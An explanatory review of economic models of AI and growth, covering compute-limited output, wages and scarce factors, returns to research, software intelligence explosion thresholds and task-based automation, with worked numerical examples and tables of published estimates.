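Delays in investment can temporarily hurt people whose work machines can do, even if nothing is scarce in the long run. Korinek and Stiglitz expect demand for human labour to dip while the buildings and equipment that complement it catch up with the supply of machine workers. They cite a study in which this adjustment may take decades. If investors build the equipment in advance, wages may instead rise for a while.

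### An economy limited by compute

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, works out what happens when compute is the input that limits everything else but its supply keeps growing. In his model, output comes from many tasks. People or machines can do each task i, and the amount done is

X_i = L_i + C_i/m_i

where L_i is human labour, C_i is compute and m_i is the compute needed to match one unit of human work. Output has constant returns to all the tasks together. Restrepo assumes that every m_i eventually becomes finite, which is his definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that total compute grows without limit.

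Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is essential to growth, because output can't grow forever unless the amount of this work also grows without limit or an extra unit of it becomes infinitely valuable. His examples include producing energy, doing science and keeping order. Accessory work (his term in the July 2025 draft, which he later changed to "supplementary") can stay fixed as output grows without an extra unit becoming infinitely valuable. He suggests that this kind includes hospitality, crafts and perhaps academic economics.

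Restrepo's definition of a bottleneck is broader than the everyday one. In a CES function with any finite σ, the marginal product of a fixed input rises without limit as output grows, so every task is a bottleneck under this definition. This is true even at σ = 2, where the shortage never stops growth.

Machines eventually take on all bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it. If only people did a bottleneck task, its value would rise until it exceeded the value of the compute needed to do it. Moving some compute to the task would then raise output.

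Constant returns determines what happens next. When machines do some of every task, m_i hours of compute and one hour of human work on task i are interchangeable. The economy in effect has a single pool of resources, C + Σ m_i·L_i, to divide among the tasks. Doubling the pool allows it to double every task, which doubles output, so

Y = B·(C + Σ m_i·L_i)

where B is a constant. Output is linear in compute even if the tasks themselves are strong complements.

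A small example shows the change. An economy combines desk work and repair work with σ = 0.5 and equal weights, and it has one unit of human labour. Machines need 1 unit of compute to do a unit of desk work and 9 units to do a unit of repair work, if they can do repair work at all.

| Compute | Output if only people can do repairs | Labour's share | Output if machines can do both | Labour's share |
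|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 75% | 1.5 | 75% |
| 10 | 1.8 | 91% | 2.4 | 47% |
| 100 | 2.0 | 99% | 13.6 | 8% |

Until compute (C) reaches 3, machine repairs use compute that would be worth more elsewhere, so being able to do them makes no difference. Above 3, output is (C + 9)/8. The wage stays at 1.125, the value of the compute that a worker saves, and all further growth goes to the owners of compute.

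Restrepo calls this a compute-binding transition because the know-how exists before there is enough compute to use it. Wages change smoothly in this case. In an algorithm-binding transition, there is enough compute before anyone has the know-how. If nobody worked out how to automate repairs until compute had reached 100, the wage would have risen to 1.96 by then. The discovery would immediately lower it to 1.125 and raise output from 2 to 13.6.

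The labour share may take some time to collapse. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at 10^21 operations per second, based on a 2023 estimate. His range for a human brain is 10^15 to 10^18 operations per second, so a billion brains at the low end amount to 10^24. Compute would have to grow a thousandfold to match them, which would take a little over eight years if it doubled every ten months.

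In an extension of Restrepo's model, compute is also used for research. With no parallelisation penalty (λ = 1), output in the long run grows at (1 + 1/β) times the growth rate of compute, where β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If 1/β is 0.32 and compute grows by 20% a year, output grows by about 26%. The only reason growth does not explode is that Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given. If the economy bought its compute with a constant share of output, θ would be one and the same value of 1/β would make growth hyperbolic.

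In *Discussion*, their published comment on the model, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) urge economists to explain the supply of compute instead of assuming it. They are less confident than Restrepo that compute will keep growing exponentially. Annual gains in the performance of ordinary microprocessors fell from 52% around the turn of the century to 4% between 2015 and 2018. Graphics chips have kept improving for longer but face the same physical limits. Thompson et al. also consider constant returns to labour and compute alone a strong assumption, because it requires AI to replace materials, space and energy as well as workers.

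### Tasks that machines may never do

Restrepo's results also depend on every m_i being finite. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, questions this for physical work. Moravec's paradox is that seeing, moving and handling objects, which people find easy, can take far more computation than reasoning that people find hard. Bara supposes that at least one essential physical task has an infinite m_i, so no amount of compute can do it.

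If physical and cognitive work combine in a Cobb-Douglas function with exponents of 0.5, workers keep half of all income forever. With a fixed workforce of constant productivity, output grows half as fast as compute. This seems fairly comfortable for workers, but it depends on σ being one. In the repair example, where σ is 0.5, workers' share approaches 100% and growth stops. Jones and Tonetti, who calibrated a model of automation to the historical record, take σ among tasks to be substantially below one. In their simulations growth accelerates, but very slowly, because human labour improves slowly and continues to constrain output.

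Whether automating a task takes infinite compute or just a very large amount makes a big practical difference. In Bara's numerical example, physical work needs ten million times as much compute as cognitive work. Machines can take it over after 92 years if compute grows by 22% a year, or after 22 years if compute doubles every ten months. (The example has only about half a million full-time workers, so neither figure is a forecast.) Restrepo makes a similar argument about work that seems to need a human touch, such as therapy. He suggests that enough compute could make up for any shortcoming, though the expense might not be worthwhile.

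A task that only humans can do need not limit growth. Thompson and colleagues doubt that machines could ever replace athletes, since human struggle is part of what spectators pay for. But they point out that growth only requires machines to do some set of tasks that is enough on its own to expand output without limit. Humans would therefore remain a bottleneck only if some task were both impossible to automate and essential to further growth. Physical work as a whole is clearly essential today, but that doesn't show that any part of it is impossible to automate.

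### Who is paid for scarcity

Restrepo concludes that workers as a group would earn at least as much after AGI as before it. If a small group of them set up a zone without AI and worked as people did before, constant returns would let them produce as much per person as the old economy did, so competitive wages outside the zone can't be lower than that. He acknowledges that the argument fails if production also needs land, because the zone would have to outbid the AI economy for it.

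Korinek and Stiglitz reach the less favourable conclusion by including such a factor. They start with a constant-returns function, Y = F(K, H + M), in which human labour H and machine labour M are perfect substitutes. Euler's theorem implies that an extra machine worker adds its marginal product to output and also moves income from labour to capital. If Y = K^0.4·L^0.6, where L = H + M, and there are 100 units each of K and L, adding one machine worker lowers the total wages of the existing 100 workers by about 0.24 and raises the income of capital owners by the same amount.

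If the complementary factor is reproducible capital, its higher return attracts investment, and wages can recover fully. But if the factor is land, a higher price can't increase the supply. The fixed supply eventually limits growth, real wages fall, and the gains go to landowners.

How far wages fall again depends on σ. If labour, human and machine together, has a weight of 0.9 and land has 0.1, a hundredfold increase in labour lowers the wage by 37% when σ is 1 and by 99% when σ is 0.5. Landowners' income rises 63-fold and 84-fold respectively. Investors would stop building machine workers once the machines no longer earned back their cost, so wages could fall this far only if the machines became correspondingly cheap.

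Scarcity can lower living standards even when production doesn't need land. People with rising incomes from capital may bid up the price of housing near city centres, so workers on unchanged wages have to move further out. Trammell and Korinek note that the same equations apply if the scarce factor is a skill that some people have and others can't acquire, in which case automation can raise the pay of those who have it and reduce everyone else's.

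However, owning a fixed input doesn't guarantee a lasting income. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) models a fixed stock of compute that becomes steadily more productive while demand for its output stays the same. The owners' income falls almost to zero unless compute places a binding limit on how much the economy can produce. The basic point that an input earns a scarcity payment only while people want more than it can supply is sound, but Song relied heavily on AI tools for the derivations and notes that the proofs still need a final human check.

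Korinek and Stiglitz suggest taxing the fixed input that causes the problem. A tax on land doesn't reduce the amount of land, so a government could tax landowners' gains and compensate workers without making the economy less productive. This works less well for inputs whose supply is only slow to grow. A tax on the high profits from today's chips would barely reduce this year's supply, but if chipmakers expected it to last, they would build fewer factories and prolong the shortage.

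## Returns to research: when progress speeds up or slows down

Unlike land and chips, ideas don't run short when more people use them, but someone has to find them first. Whether ideas can keep growth going depends on how much progress a given amount of research produces, and on how quickly that progress shrinks once people have made the easier discoveries.

### The research production function

Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, modified Romer's model of research, and many models of AI progress now use the resulting equation:

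dA/dt = d·R^λ·A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, such as the productivity of an economy or the efficiency of a piece of software, and dA/dt is how much it rises in a year. R is research effort, for example the number of researchers. The constant d converts effort into progress, and its value depends on the units.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how progress changes when more people do research at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the progress made in a year, but if λ is 0.5, it multiplies progress by only 1.41. This shortfall is the parallelisation penalty, which economists also call "stepping on toes".

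The last term, A^(1−β), is the effect of past discoveries on new ones. Existing ideas can help, as computers help with almost every kind of research, but the easiest discoveries are also already gone. Dividing both sides by A shows what β (beta) does to proportional progress:

growth rate of A = d·R^λ·A^(−β)

Each time technology doubles, the growth rate from the same effort falls by a factor of 2^β. The table shows an economy with constant research effort whose technology starts at 1 and initially grows by 2% a year.

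| β | Technology after 100 years | Growth rate after 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.4 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 1% |
| 1 | 3 | 0.67% |
| 3 | 1.9 | 0.29% |

If β is 1, technology rises by the same amount every year. If β is above 1, it rises by less each year than the year before, but progress never stops in this model, however hard ideas are to find.

### Why a second laboratory is not like a second factory

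The replication argument gives production constant returns to machines and workers, but it does not establish constant returns in research (λ = 1). The computers a second factory makes are as useful as the first factory's, whereas a second laboratory that finds the same idea as the first adds nothing, because ideas are non-rival and everyone could already use that one.

If each laboratory has a 50% chance of making a particular discovery this year, two working independently have a 75% chance that at least one succeeds. Doubling the effort multiplies expected progress by 1.5, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.6. If each had only a 1% chance, two would have a 1.99% chance, and λ would be almost 1. Duplication is therefore worst when everyone is pursuing the same obvious idea. A perfect copy of a laboratory, with the same people taking the same steps, would add nothing. Copies of a single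 AI model might come closer to this than human researchers do, unless their developers gave them different things to try.

Replication doesn't determine the exponent on A either, because adding a second copy of every book to a library adds no new ideas. Economists therefore have to estimate the degree of the research production function, which is 1 + λ − β in R and A together. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a survey of estimation methods, cites a meta-analysis that found fairly strong diminishing returns to research effort.

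### More researchers, but no faster growth

Romer's 1990 model set λ to 1 and β to 0, which reduces the growth rate to d·R. The same research effort then yields the same percentage improvement however advanced technology is. If 1,000 researchers produce growth of 2% a year, doubling their number to 2,000 raises growth permanently to 4%.

In another 1995 paper, Jones compared this prediction with the historical record. The number of scientists and engineers in American research had grown more than fivefold since the early 1950s, so growth that started at 2% should have passed 10%, but growth rates had shown no lasting rise.

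Jones's modified model explains this with a positive β. For technology to grow at a constant rate, R^λ must rise as fast as A^β. This means that λ times the growth rate of effort must equal β times the growth rate of technology:

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of R = r × growth rate of R

Steady growth is now compatible with a rising number of researchers, and would fade if that number stopped rising. A one-off doubling of research effort speeds up progress only for a while, but it leaves technology 2^r times as high as it would otherwise have been, a gain of 25% when r = 0.32. In this model, scale therefore still affects the level of income, but not its long-run growth rate. In *Growth*, a review of such models, Jones (1998) traces this to the non-rivalry of ideas, which generally makes either the growth rate or the level of income depend on the size of the population.

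This ratio matches the earlier definition of r based on cumulative research. If λ is 1, integrating the research equation shows that A^β rises in proportion to cumulative effort. Once A is far above its starting level, doubling cumulative effort multiplies A by 2^(1/β), which is 2^r. The factor is also 2^r for other values of λ if effort grows exponentially.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues tested the idea on the whole economy and on particular industries, products and firms. They treated growth as the number of researchers multiplied by the growth each one produces, which they call research productivity. Across their cases, research effort rose substantially while research productivity fell sharply. Doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might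 be running out of ideas* (2017), which covered an earlier version of the paper, reports that research productivity for semiconductors fell by about 6.8% a year.

Returns to research can be high even when ideas are getting much harder to find, as they are for chips. If research effort grew at 6.8% a year, it took about ten years to double. Chip density doubled roughly every two years under Moore's law, so each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of density, which makes r about 5.

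For the American economy as a whole, r is much lower. The measure of technology here is total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain. From 1948 to 2014 it grew by 1.41% a year while research input grew by 5.15%, and dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 0.27. Bloom and colleagues assumed λ = 1 and estimated β at about 3.1, which gives the 0.32 that Erdil and Besiroglu used for the whole economy.

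Erdil and colleagues refitted these data with a model that allows for random variation and got an r of about 0.25. They could not rule out that research input had no effect on productivity (λ = 0, p = 0.13). Both series grew fairly steadily, with a correlation of 0.974, so nearly seven decades of data provide about as much information on the separate exponents as three independent observations would. Romer's values still fit badly, because growth didn't rise with the number of researchers. But using 0.32 assumes that the researchers caused the growth, which the data only weakly support.

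### When AI does the research

In all these cases people did the research, and better technology did not directly produce more researchers. If AI systems did all the research on AI software, it would. Let C be the physical compute that runs these systems, and let A be the efficiency of their software, so that doubling A lets the same chips do twice as much research. Research effort is then the effective compute, R = C·A, and the research equation becomes

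dA/dt = d·(C·A)^λ·A^(1−β) = d·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

Better software adds λ to the exponent by enlarging the AI workforce, while β still reflects the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Dividing by A gives

growth rate of A = d·C^λ·A^(λ−β)

If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises with A and progress is hyperbolic, while if λ is smaller, progress slows. Since r is λ/β, the threshold is r = 1. With a fixed stock of chips, an r above 1 would cause a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration driven by software alone.

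At r = 1, the research production function is homogeneous of degree one in effort and technology together, and growth is exponential. This corresponds to θ = 1 in the model of capital, but for research there is no replication argument for expecting r to be exactly one. Progress could fade, stay exponential or become explosive, depending on the measured value of r.

The threshold is also much harder to reach than r + θ > 1, the condition for accelerating growth in a whole economy. With a fixed stock of chips, reinvested output adds nothing, so research has to provide all of the feedback. The whole-economy r of 0.32 is far below the threshold for the software loop.

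Fixed compute doesn't cap progress in this model. C appears only in the multiplier C^λ, so it affects how fast progress is but not whether it speeds up or slows down. Each time A doubles, the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. With λ = 1 and r = 1.2, β is 0.83 and each doubling takes 11% less time than the one before. With r = 0.8, β is 1.25 and each takes 19% longer. The table assumes the first doubling takes 12 months.

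| Doubling of A | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 5th | 7.6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 10th | 4.2 months | 12 months | 57 months |
| 20th | 1.3 months | 12 months | 323 months |

If the stock of chips were twice as large from the start, every entry would be half as long, but the proportional changes from row to row would stay the same. With r = 0.8, a one-off doubling of compute offsets the slowing from only four doublings of software efficiency. Steady growth in compute does more, because the growth rate of software efficiency then tends towards r/(1−r) times that of compute, or four times when r is 0.8. A value of r below one therefore rules out an explosion from software alone, but not rapid progress while the supply of chips is growing.

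Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends only on whether r is above or below the threshold, but λ also affects how quickly the pace changes. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's large model of AI automation, uses λ = 0.4 and β = 0.32 for software by default, so r is 1.25. In the software loop, each doubling would then take about 5% less time than the last. With the same r and λ = 1, it would take about 13% less. *GATE* allows for about a factor of ten of uncertainty in β, so its range for r includes values on both sides of the threshold.

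In this loop, R = C·A holds exactly if A measures how much work a trained model does on a given set of chips. Many efficiency estimates instead measure the compute needed to train a model. If doubling training efficiency made the AI workforce only 1.41 times as productive, R would rise with the square root of A, and r would have to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate.

### Estimates of r for software

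The best data come from chess. Stockfish is a free chess program whose developers have regularly measured its playing strength, and Erdil and colleagues converted the gains into savings in computing time. A gain of about 99 points on the Elo scale, the standard rating system for chess, is equivalent to doubling the program's speed. They measured research input by the number of tests developers ran each day on proposed changes. From 255 observations of the program's efficiency, they estimated λ at 0.39, β at 0.48 and r at about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

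Dividing the growth rate of efficiency (55% a year) by that of the number of tests (23% a year) gives a ratio of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value. This shortcut works well when both series have grown exponentially for a long time, but it can be badly wrong when a project is still building on a low starting level. For example, a constant number of tests a day would still have improved the program, but the growth rate of effort would have been zero and the ratio infinite.

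The chess result is statistically compatible with an r slightly above one. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* calls the result weak evidence against an explosion, if AI research resembles work on chess engines. One difference is that the chess estimate measures research input in tests, which need computers as well as ideas. More AI researchers would have the same effect only if they could also run more tests.

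For other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress over several years. They started with a range of possible values for r, from about 0.03 to 37, and used Bayesian statistics to narrow it based on that average. In computer vision, efficiency doubled every nine months from 2012 to 2022, and they measured research input by the number of people publishing on the subject. Their median estimate of r was 1.44. They applied the same method to reinforcement learning (systems that learn by trial and error), linear programming (finding the best plan under a set of constraints) and SAT solvers (programs that search for a way to satisfy many logical conditions at once).

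Ho and Whitfill, in a 2025 post for Epoch AI, repeated the exercise, counting papers instead of authors, and added language models. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collects these and other published values, including 1.2 from Davidson and Houlden (2025) and a range of 1 to 4 from Eth and Davidson (2025). Tadepalli's own calculation, which a later section covers, separates efficiency from the range of tasks AI can do.

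| Source | Software | Data and method | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess | Tests, 255 observations | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | Authors, one growth rate | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Authors, one growth rate | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming | Authors, one growth rate | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
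| Erdil and colleagues | SAT solvers | Authors, one growth rate | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI software | Based on computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | Papers, one growth rate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | Papers, one growth rate | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

The range for chess is a 95% interval that Tadepalli calculated from the standard error. The ranges for Erdil and colleagues' other estimates and for Ho and Whitfill's estimates are 90% intervals.

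Most of the eight central values are above one, but they are not independent evidence. Three are based on computer vision, and the Bayesian medians are close to the results of simple division (1.44 against 1.45 for vision, and 1.58 against 1.66 for reinforcement learning). Chess is the only case with enough data to check simple division, which overestimated r there by a factor of three. Nobody knows whether the error is as large elsewhere, but if it were, r for vision would be about 0.5. Epoch AI therefore gives the chess estimate more weight than the others, but still considers values above one very plausible.

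Some of the underlying numbers also look odd. The vision estimate has a median λ of 1.41, which means doubling the number of researchers would multiply the pace of progress by 2.7. Ho and Whitfill consider exponents above one unrealistic, and hope that the ratio r is more reliable than λ or β alone. That hope is reasonable when both series grow exponentially, because their growth rates determine r but not λ or β. But even an accurate r would then leave the speed of an acceleration uncertain.

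### What counts as research effort

Much of the disagreement over r comes from deciding whose work to count. Suppose software efficiency doubles four times while the number of specialists also doubles four times. Then r is about 1. If the relevant field is broader and its workforce doubled only twice, r is about 2. This choice especially affects estimates for new fields, where a small group of specialists can grow much faster than the wider community whose work they draw on.

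For example, papers on language processing leave out discoveries from other fields that language models rely on. Transformers, the design behind modern language models, use residual connections, which came from computer vision and let information skip over layers of a neural network. The papers also cover little of the work of training models, much of which companies never publish.

Ho and Whitfill therefore tried another measure, based on OpenAI's staff and computing budget since late 2022. By their figures, efficiency roughly tripled each year, while staff grew 2.3-fold and spending on compute 3.7-fold. They gave compute a weight of 0.67, its estimated share of research costs. If compute and labour have constant returns together, combined input grew about 3.2-fold a year, which puts r at about 0.96. The paper count had put it at 1.89, with an interval entirely above one, so changing the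 measure of input was enough to move language models across the threshold. (Both values apply when labour and compute grow together, and Ho and Whitfill's baseline adjustment for a fixed supply of experimental compute would cut them by about two-thirds.)

The OpenAI figure leaves out academic research, which probably biases it downward. The company uses ideas from universities, where staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than in AI companies, so counting academic research would lower the growth of total input and raise r. But nobody has good figures for academic computing over time, and counting all of computer vision would include a lot of work unrelated to language models.

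Older technologies have the same problem. Bloom and colleagues considered studying the falling price of artificial light but gave up because the relevant research ranged from electric generators to LEDs, and they couldn't construct a series that covered it all. Even a correct list of researchers may not measure effort well. Rapid hiring can push up wages, so twice the spending buys less than twice the research, and new recruits may be less productive than existing staff. Causation can also run backwards if companies put more people into a field because it looks promising. Erdil and colleagues looked for a way to separate the two directions of causation in the chess data but didn't find a convincing one.

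Progress is hard to measure too. Software may have improved far more for large systems than for small ones, so a single efficiency figure averages very different cases. Ho and Whitfill had to assume that language models improved at a constant rate, though they think progress may have sped up with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

Even with better data on the past, applying the research equation to a software intelligence explosion would require a large extrapolation. Economists developed the equation for economies in which researchers and productivity grow by a few per cent a year. In a software intelligence explosion, research effort could grow by orders of magnitude within a few years. Taken literally, the equation implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes, because it sets no limit on how much work people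 can do in parallel. But some discoveries have to come before others, and experiments take time. Philip Trammell has proposed an alternative in which research effort and existing technology are complements, so a surge in effort produces only limited progress at once. His model is more realistic but harder to estimate.

The equation also treats better AI researchers as if there were more of them. Ho and Whitfill point out that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would probably contribute very little to research. If researchers' intelligence matters much more than their number, the feedback could be stronger than r implies. But intelligence may have risen much more slowly than effective compute, which would make the measured returns lower.

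Ho and Whitfill conclude that further analysis of existing data would reveal little more, and that researchers should run experiments instead. They propose giving randomly chosen researchers different computing budgets and comparing how many useful innovations each produces. This would separate the effect of compute from the effects of talent and of how promising a field looks, which the historical record does not. They also suggest testing how much of the measured progress in software comes from better training data, and whether methods that work in small models still work in large ones. Few organisations could afford to run the second test at the largest scale, because it needs as much compute as training a leading model.

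## How automation turns labour into a reproducible input

In the software loop, AI systems do all the research. For some time, though, machines may do only part of the work in each sector. Economists model this stage by dividing work into tasks and assuming that machines take over a growing share of them.

### The task model

The economist Joseph Zeira proposed the standard version in 1998, and Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, applied it to AI in 2019. In its simplest form, output is a product of tasks:

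Y = X1^e1·X2^e2·…·Xn^en

The exponents add up to one, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is also one. A unit of labour does one unit of any task, and once machines can do a task, a unit of capital does it instead.

Suppose there are ten equally important tasks, each with an exponent of 0.1, and machines do four of them. Firms spread capital evenly over those four and labour evenly over the other six, so output is (K/4)^0.4·(L/6)^0.6, which is a constant times K^0.4·L^0.6. If machines take over three more tasks, output becomes (K/7)^0.7·(L/3)^0.3.

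In general, if machines take over a share f of the tasks that people do, capital's exponent rises from a to a + f(1−a), and labour's falls from 1−a to (1−a)(1−f). The exponents still add up to one, so capital and labour together still have constant returns. In the example, f is 0.5, so the exponent on capital, the only reproducible input here, rises from 0.4 to 0.7. Doubling capital alone then raises output by 62%, up from 32% before automation.

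Automation doesn't always raise output immediately. With 100 units each of capital and labour, automating the three tasks would lower output from 19.6 to 18.4, because there would be too little capital for each automated task. With 1,000 units of capital, it would raise output from 49 to 92. As Aghion and colleagues explain, automation raises output only when there is more capital per automated task than labour per human task, so machines must be plentiful as well as capable.

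If technology improves by 1% a year, long-run growth in output per person is 1% divided by labour's exponent, for the same reason as with a fixed amount of land. In the example, this growth rate would double from 1.7% to 3.3%. Machines have been taking over tasks for two centuries, so the model implies that growth and capital's share of income should both have risen, but they were fairly stable for most of the twentieth century.

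One explanation, from Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, is that people invent new tasks about as fast as they automate old ones. Trammell and Korinek accept that this has happened, but they argue that new jobs draw on the same finite set of human abilities as old ones, so machines that matched all those abilities could do the new jobs too.

### A race between automation and abundance

Aghion and colleagues prefer another explanation, in which tasks are complements. They build on the economist William Baumol's observation that when productivity rises quickly in some sectors, as it did in farming, their products become cheap and their share of the economy shrinks. Spending shifts to whatever is essential and hard to improve.

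Let v be the share of all tasks that machines do, including those they did before AI. With ρ = (σ−1)/σ as before, output is

Y = A·[v·(K/v)^ρ + (1−v)·(L/(1−v))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

and the ratio of capital's income to labour's is

(v/(1−v))^(1/σ)·(K/L)^ρ

If σ is below one, ρ is negative. Automation then raises capital's share of income, while a growing stock of capital lowers it. In the table's example, σ is 0.5 and machines start with 40% of tasks and 40% of income.

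| Capital multiplied by | Capital's share if machines keep 40% of tasks | Tasks machines must do to keep a 40% share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 10 | 6% | 68% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 87% |

If the race is close, growth can stay steady even as machines take over nearly every task. In one simulation by Aghion and colleagues, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year and nothing else improves. Growth settles at a constant rate, and capital's share of income levels off at about a third.

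Growth continues because a fixed workforce concentrates on ever fewer tasks. If σ is 0.5, automating 1% of the remaining human tasks each year has the same effect as making every worker about 2% more productive each year. But if automation outpaces investment by too much, capital's share tends to one and the economy comes to behave like the AK model.

In another simulation, technology also improves by 2% a year and automation proceeds at exactly the pace that keeps capital's share constant, so growth keeps accelerating. Aghion and colleagues call the required pace a knife-edge condition and acknowledge that economists don't know enough about automation to say which of the two forces will be stronger.

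### Explosive growth without full automation

The same reasoning applies to research tasks. If σ is below one and machines take over a fixed share of them, human researchers soon become the limit, so technology gets a one-time boost but its long-run growth rate doesn't change. If machines keep taking over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks, the effect is the same as faster growth in the research workforce. For example, with λ = 1 and β = 3.1, a research workforce growing by 1% a year supports technology growth of 0.32% a year. If automation adds another 2% a year to the workforce's effectiveness, technology grows by 0.97% a year.

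Aghion and colleagues distinguish two kinds of growth explosion. One is the hyperbolic growth discussed so far. In the other, milder kind, the growth rate rises without limit but output is finite at every date. This happens if production is fully automated and technology improves at a steady rate. With B = 1/3 and the saving and depreciation rates used earlier, technology growth of 1% a year would raise output growth from 4.3% to about 19% over a century.

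Hyperbolic growth needs a feedback loop through research, but if σ is one, it doesn't need full automation of anything. Let p be the exponent on capital in production and q the exponent on capital in research. Capital grows in line with output, so K is proportional to A·K^p, and therefore to A^(1/(1−p)). Substituting this into the research equation gives

growth rate of A ∝ K^q·A^(−β) ∝ A^(q/(1−p) − β)

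Growth is hyperbolic if q/(1−p) is greater than β. If the two are equal, growth is exponential, a case that Aghion and colleagues call constant returns to accumulable factors. If p and q are both 0.5, the ratio is 1, so growth is hyperbolic for any β below 1 even though people still do half of all the work.

Davidson and colleagues rewrite this condition in terms of automation. Let f_Y be the share of labour's tasks in production that AI takes over and f_A the share in research, and let γ (gamma) be capital's share in research before AI. Then 1−p is (1−a)(1−f_Y), and with λ = 1, q is γ + f_A(1−γ). Growth explodes if

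β(1−a)(1−f_Y) < γ + f_A(1−γ)

The left side is the drag from harder ideas and scarce workers, and the right side is the part of research that reproducible inputs perform. With β = 3.1, 1−a = 0.6, γ = 0.1 and no automation, the left side is 1.86 and the right side is only 0.1, so today's economy is far from the threshold.

If AI automates the same share of production and research, growth explodes once that share passes about 64%. If it automates only production, the share would have to pass 95%. Automating only research would never be enough, because the right side can't exceed 1.

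### Separating software, hardware and general research

This one-sector model assumes that every kind of research is only as productive as the economy-wide average. Davidson and colleagues therefore also consider a model with separate research sectors for software, computing hardware and everything else. AI workers run on effective compute, which is software efficiency multiplied by computing power per dollar and by spending on chips.

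To see how the loops combine, suppose that effective compute doubles. The effects are easiest to count in doublings.

In production, AI does a share f_Y of labour's work, so output rises directly by f_Y(1−a) of a doubling. Ordinary capital then grows with output, which brings the total rise to f_Y of a doubling.

In software research, total effort rises by f_S of a doubling, and software efficiency by f_S·r_S. Hardware improves by f_H·r_H in the same way.

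General research raises technology by f_A·r_A. Capital again follows, so output rises by f_A·r_A/(1−a).

If firms spend a constant share of output on chips, these effects add up to the next increase in effective compute. Growth is explosive if the original doubling produces more than one further doubling:

f_Y + f_S·r_S + f_H·r_H + f_A·r_A/(1−a) > 1

Davidson and colleagues use an r_S of about 1 for software, an r_H of 5 for hardware and an r_A of 0.32 for general research. With 1−a = 0.6, the weights on the four automation shares are 1, 1, 5 and 0.53.

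| Where AI takes over tasks | Share of tasks needed for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| All four sectors equally | 13% |
| All four, with a 10% fixed factor in production | 14% |
| Hardware research alone | 20% |
| Software research alone | About 100% |
| Production and general research | 65% |
| Production, general research and software | 39% |

The first four thresholds are Davidson and colleagues' results, and the last two follow from their formula. Without the two technology sectors, the threshold is almost the same as in the one-sector model. Adding software lowers it to 39%, and adding hardware lowers it to 13%. So the result that AI could trigger an explosion by doing about an eighth of people's work depends largely on the hardware estimate.

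*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary for general readers by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, puts the effect of automating a hardware research task at about ten times that of automating a task in producing final goods. In the formula above, hardware has five times the weight of production and about nine times the weight of general research.

The threshold for software alone matches the earlier condition for a software intelligence explosion, r above 1. Automation in other sectors makes an explosion much easier to reach. With software research fully automated and the other sectors 5% automated, as in the simulation at the start, the sum is 1.33.

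A fixed factor such as land makes little difference, for a similar reason. Suppose capital, labour and land have exponents of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. Including land lowers the weight on production from 1 to 0.83, so automating production alone could no longer sustain even exponential growth. But hardware and software research don't use land in this model, and their combined weight is still 6. A shortage that directly slowed chip research or chip production would matter much more.

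Growth also speeds up well before the threshold. If each doubling of effective compute leads to half of another, which leads to a quarter and so on, the loop doubles the effect of any outside push. If each leads to 0.9 of another, the loop multiplies the effect by ten. Davidson and colleagues find that automating 8% of tasks doubles the long-run growth rate of output, though 8% is already most of the way to the 13% threshold.

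### The largest eigenvalue

A single exponent determines whether growth fades or explodes when there is one reproducible input, but a model with several technologies that improve each other needs a matrix of exponents. The table shows this model's matrix when AI does 20% of people's work in every sector. Each entry is the percentage by which the row's technology eventually improves after a 1% improvement in the column's technology.

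| Technology that improves | After 1% better software | After 1% better hardware | After 1% better general technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.25% | 0.25% | 0.42% |
| Hardware | 1.25% | 1.25% | 2.08% |
| General technology | 0.08% | 0.08% | 0.13% |

For example, 1% better software raises effective compute by 1.25%, once people have invested the extra output in more chips. AI does a fifth of hardware research, so effort there rises by 0.25%. Since r_H is 5, hardware improves by 1.25%.

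Suppose software improves by 1%, hardware by 5% and general technology by 0.32%. Multiplying each figure by the entries in its column and adding along the rows gives further improvements of 1.63%, 8.17% and 0.52%. These are in the same proportions as the first improvements but 1.63 times as large. This factor is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix, and Davidson and colleagues' general condition for explosive growth is that this eigenvalue exceeds one.

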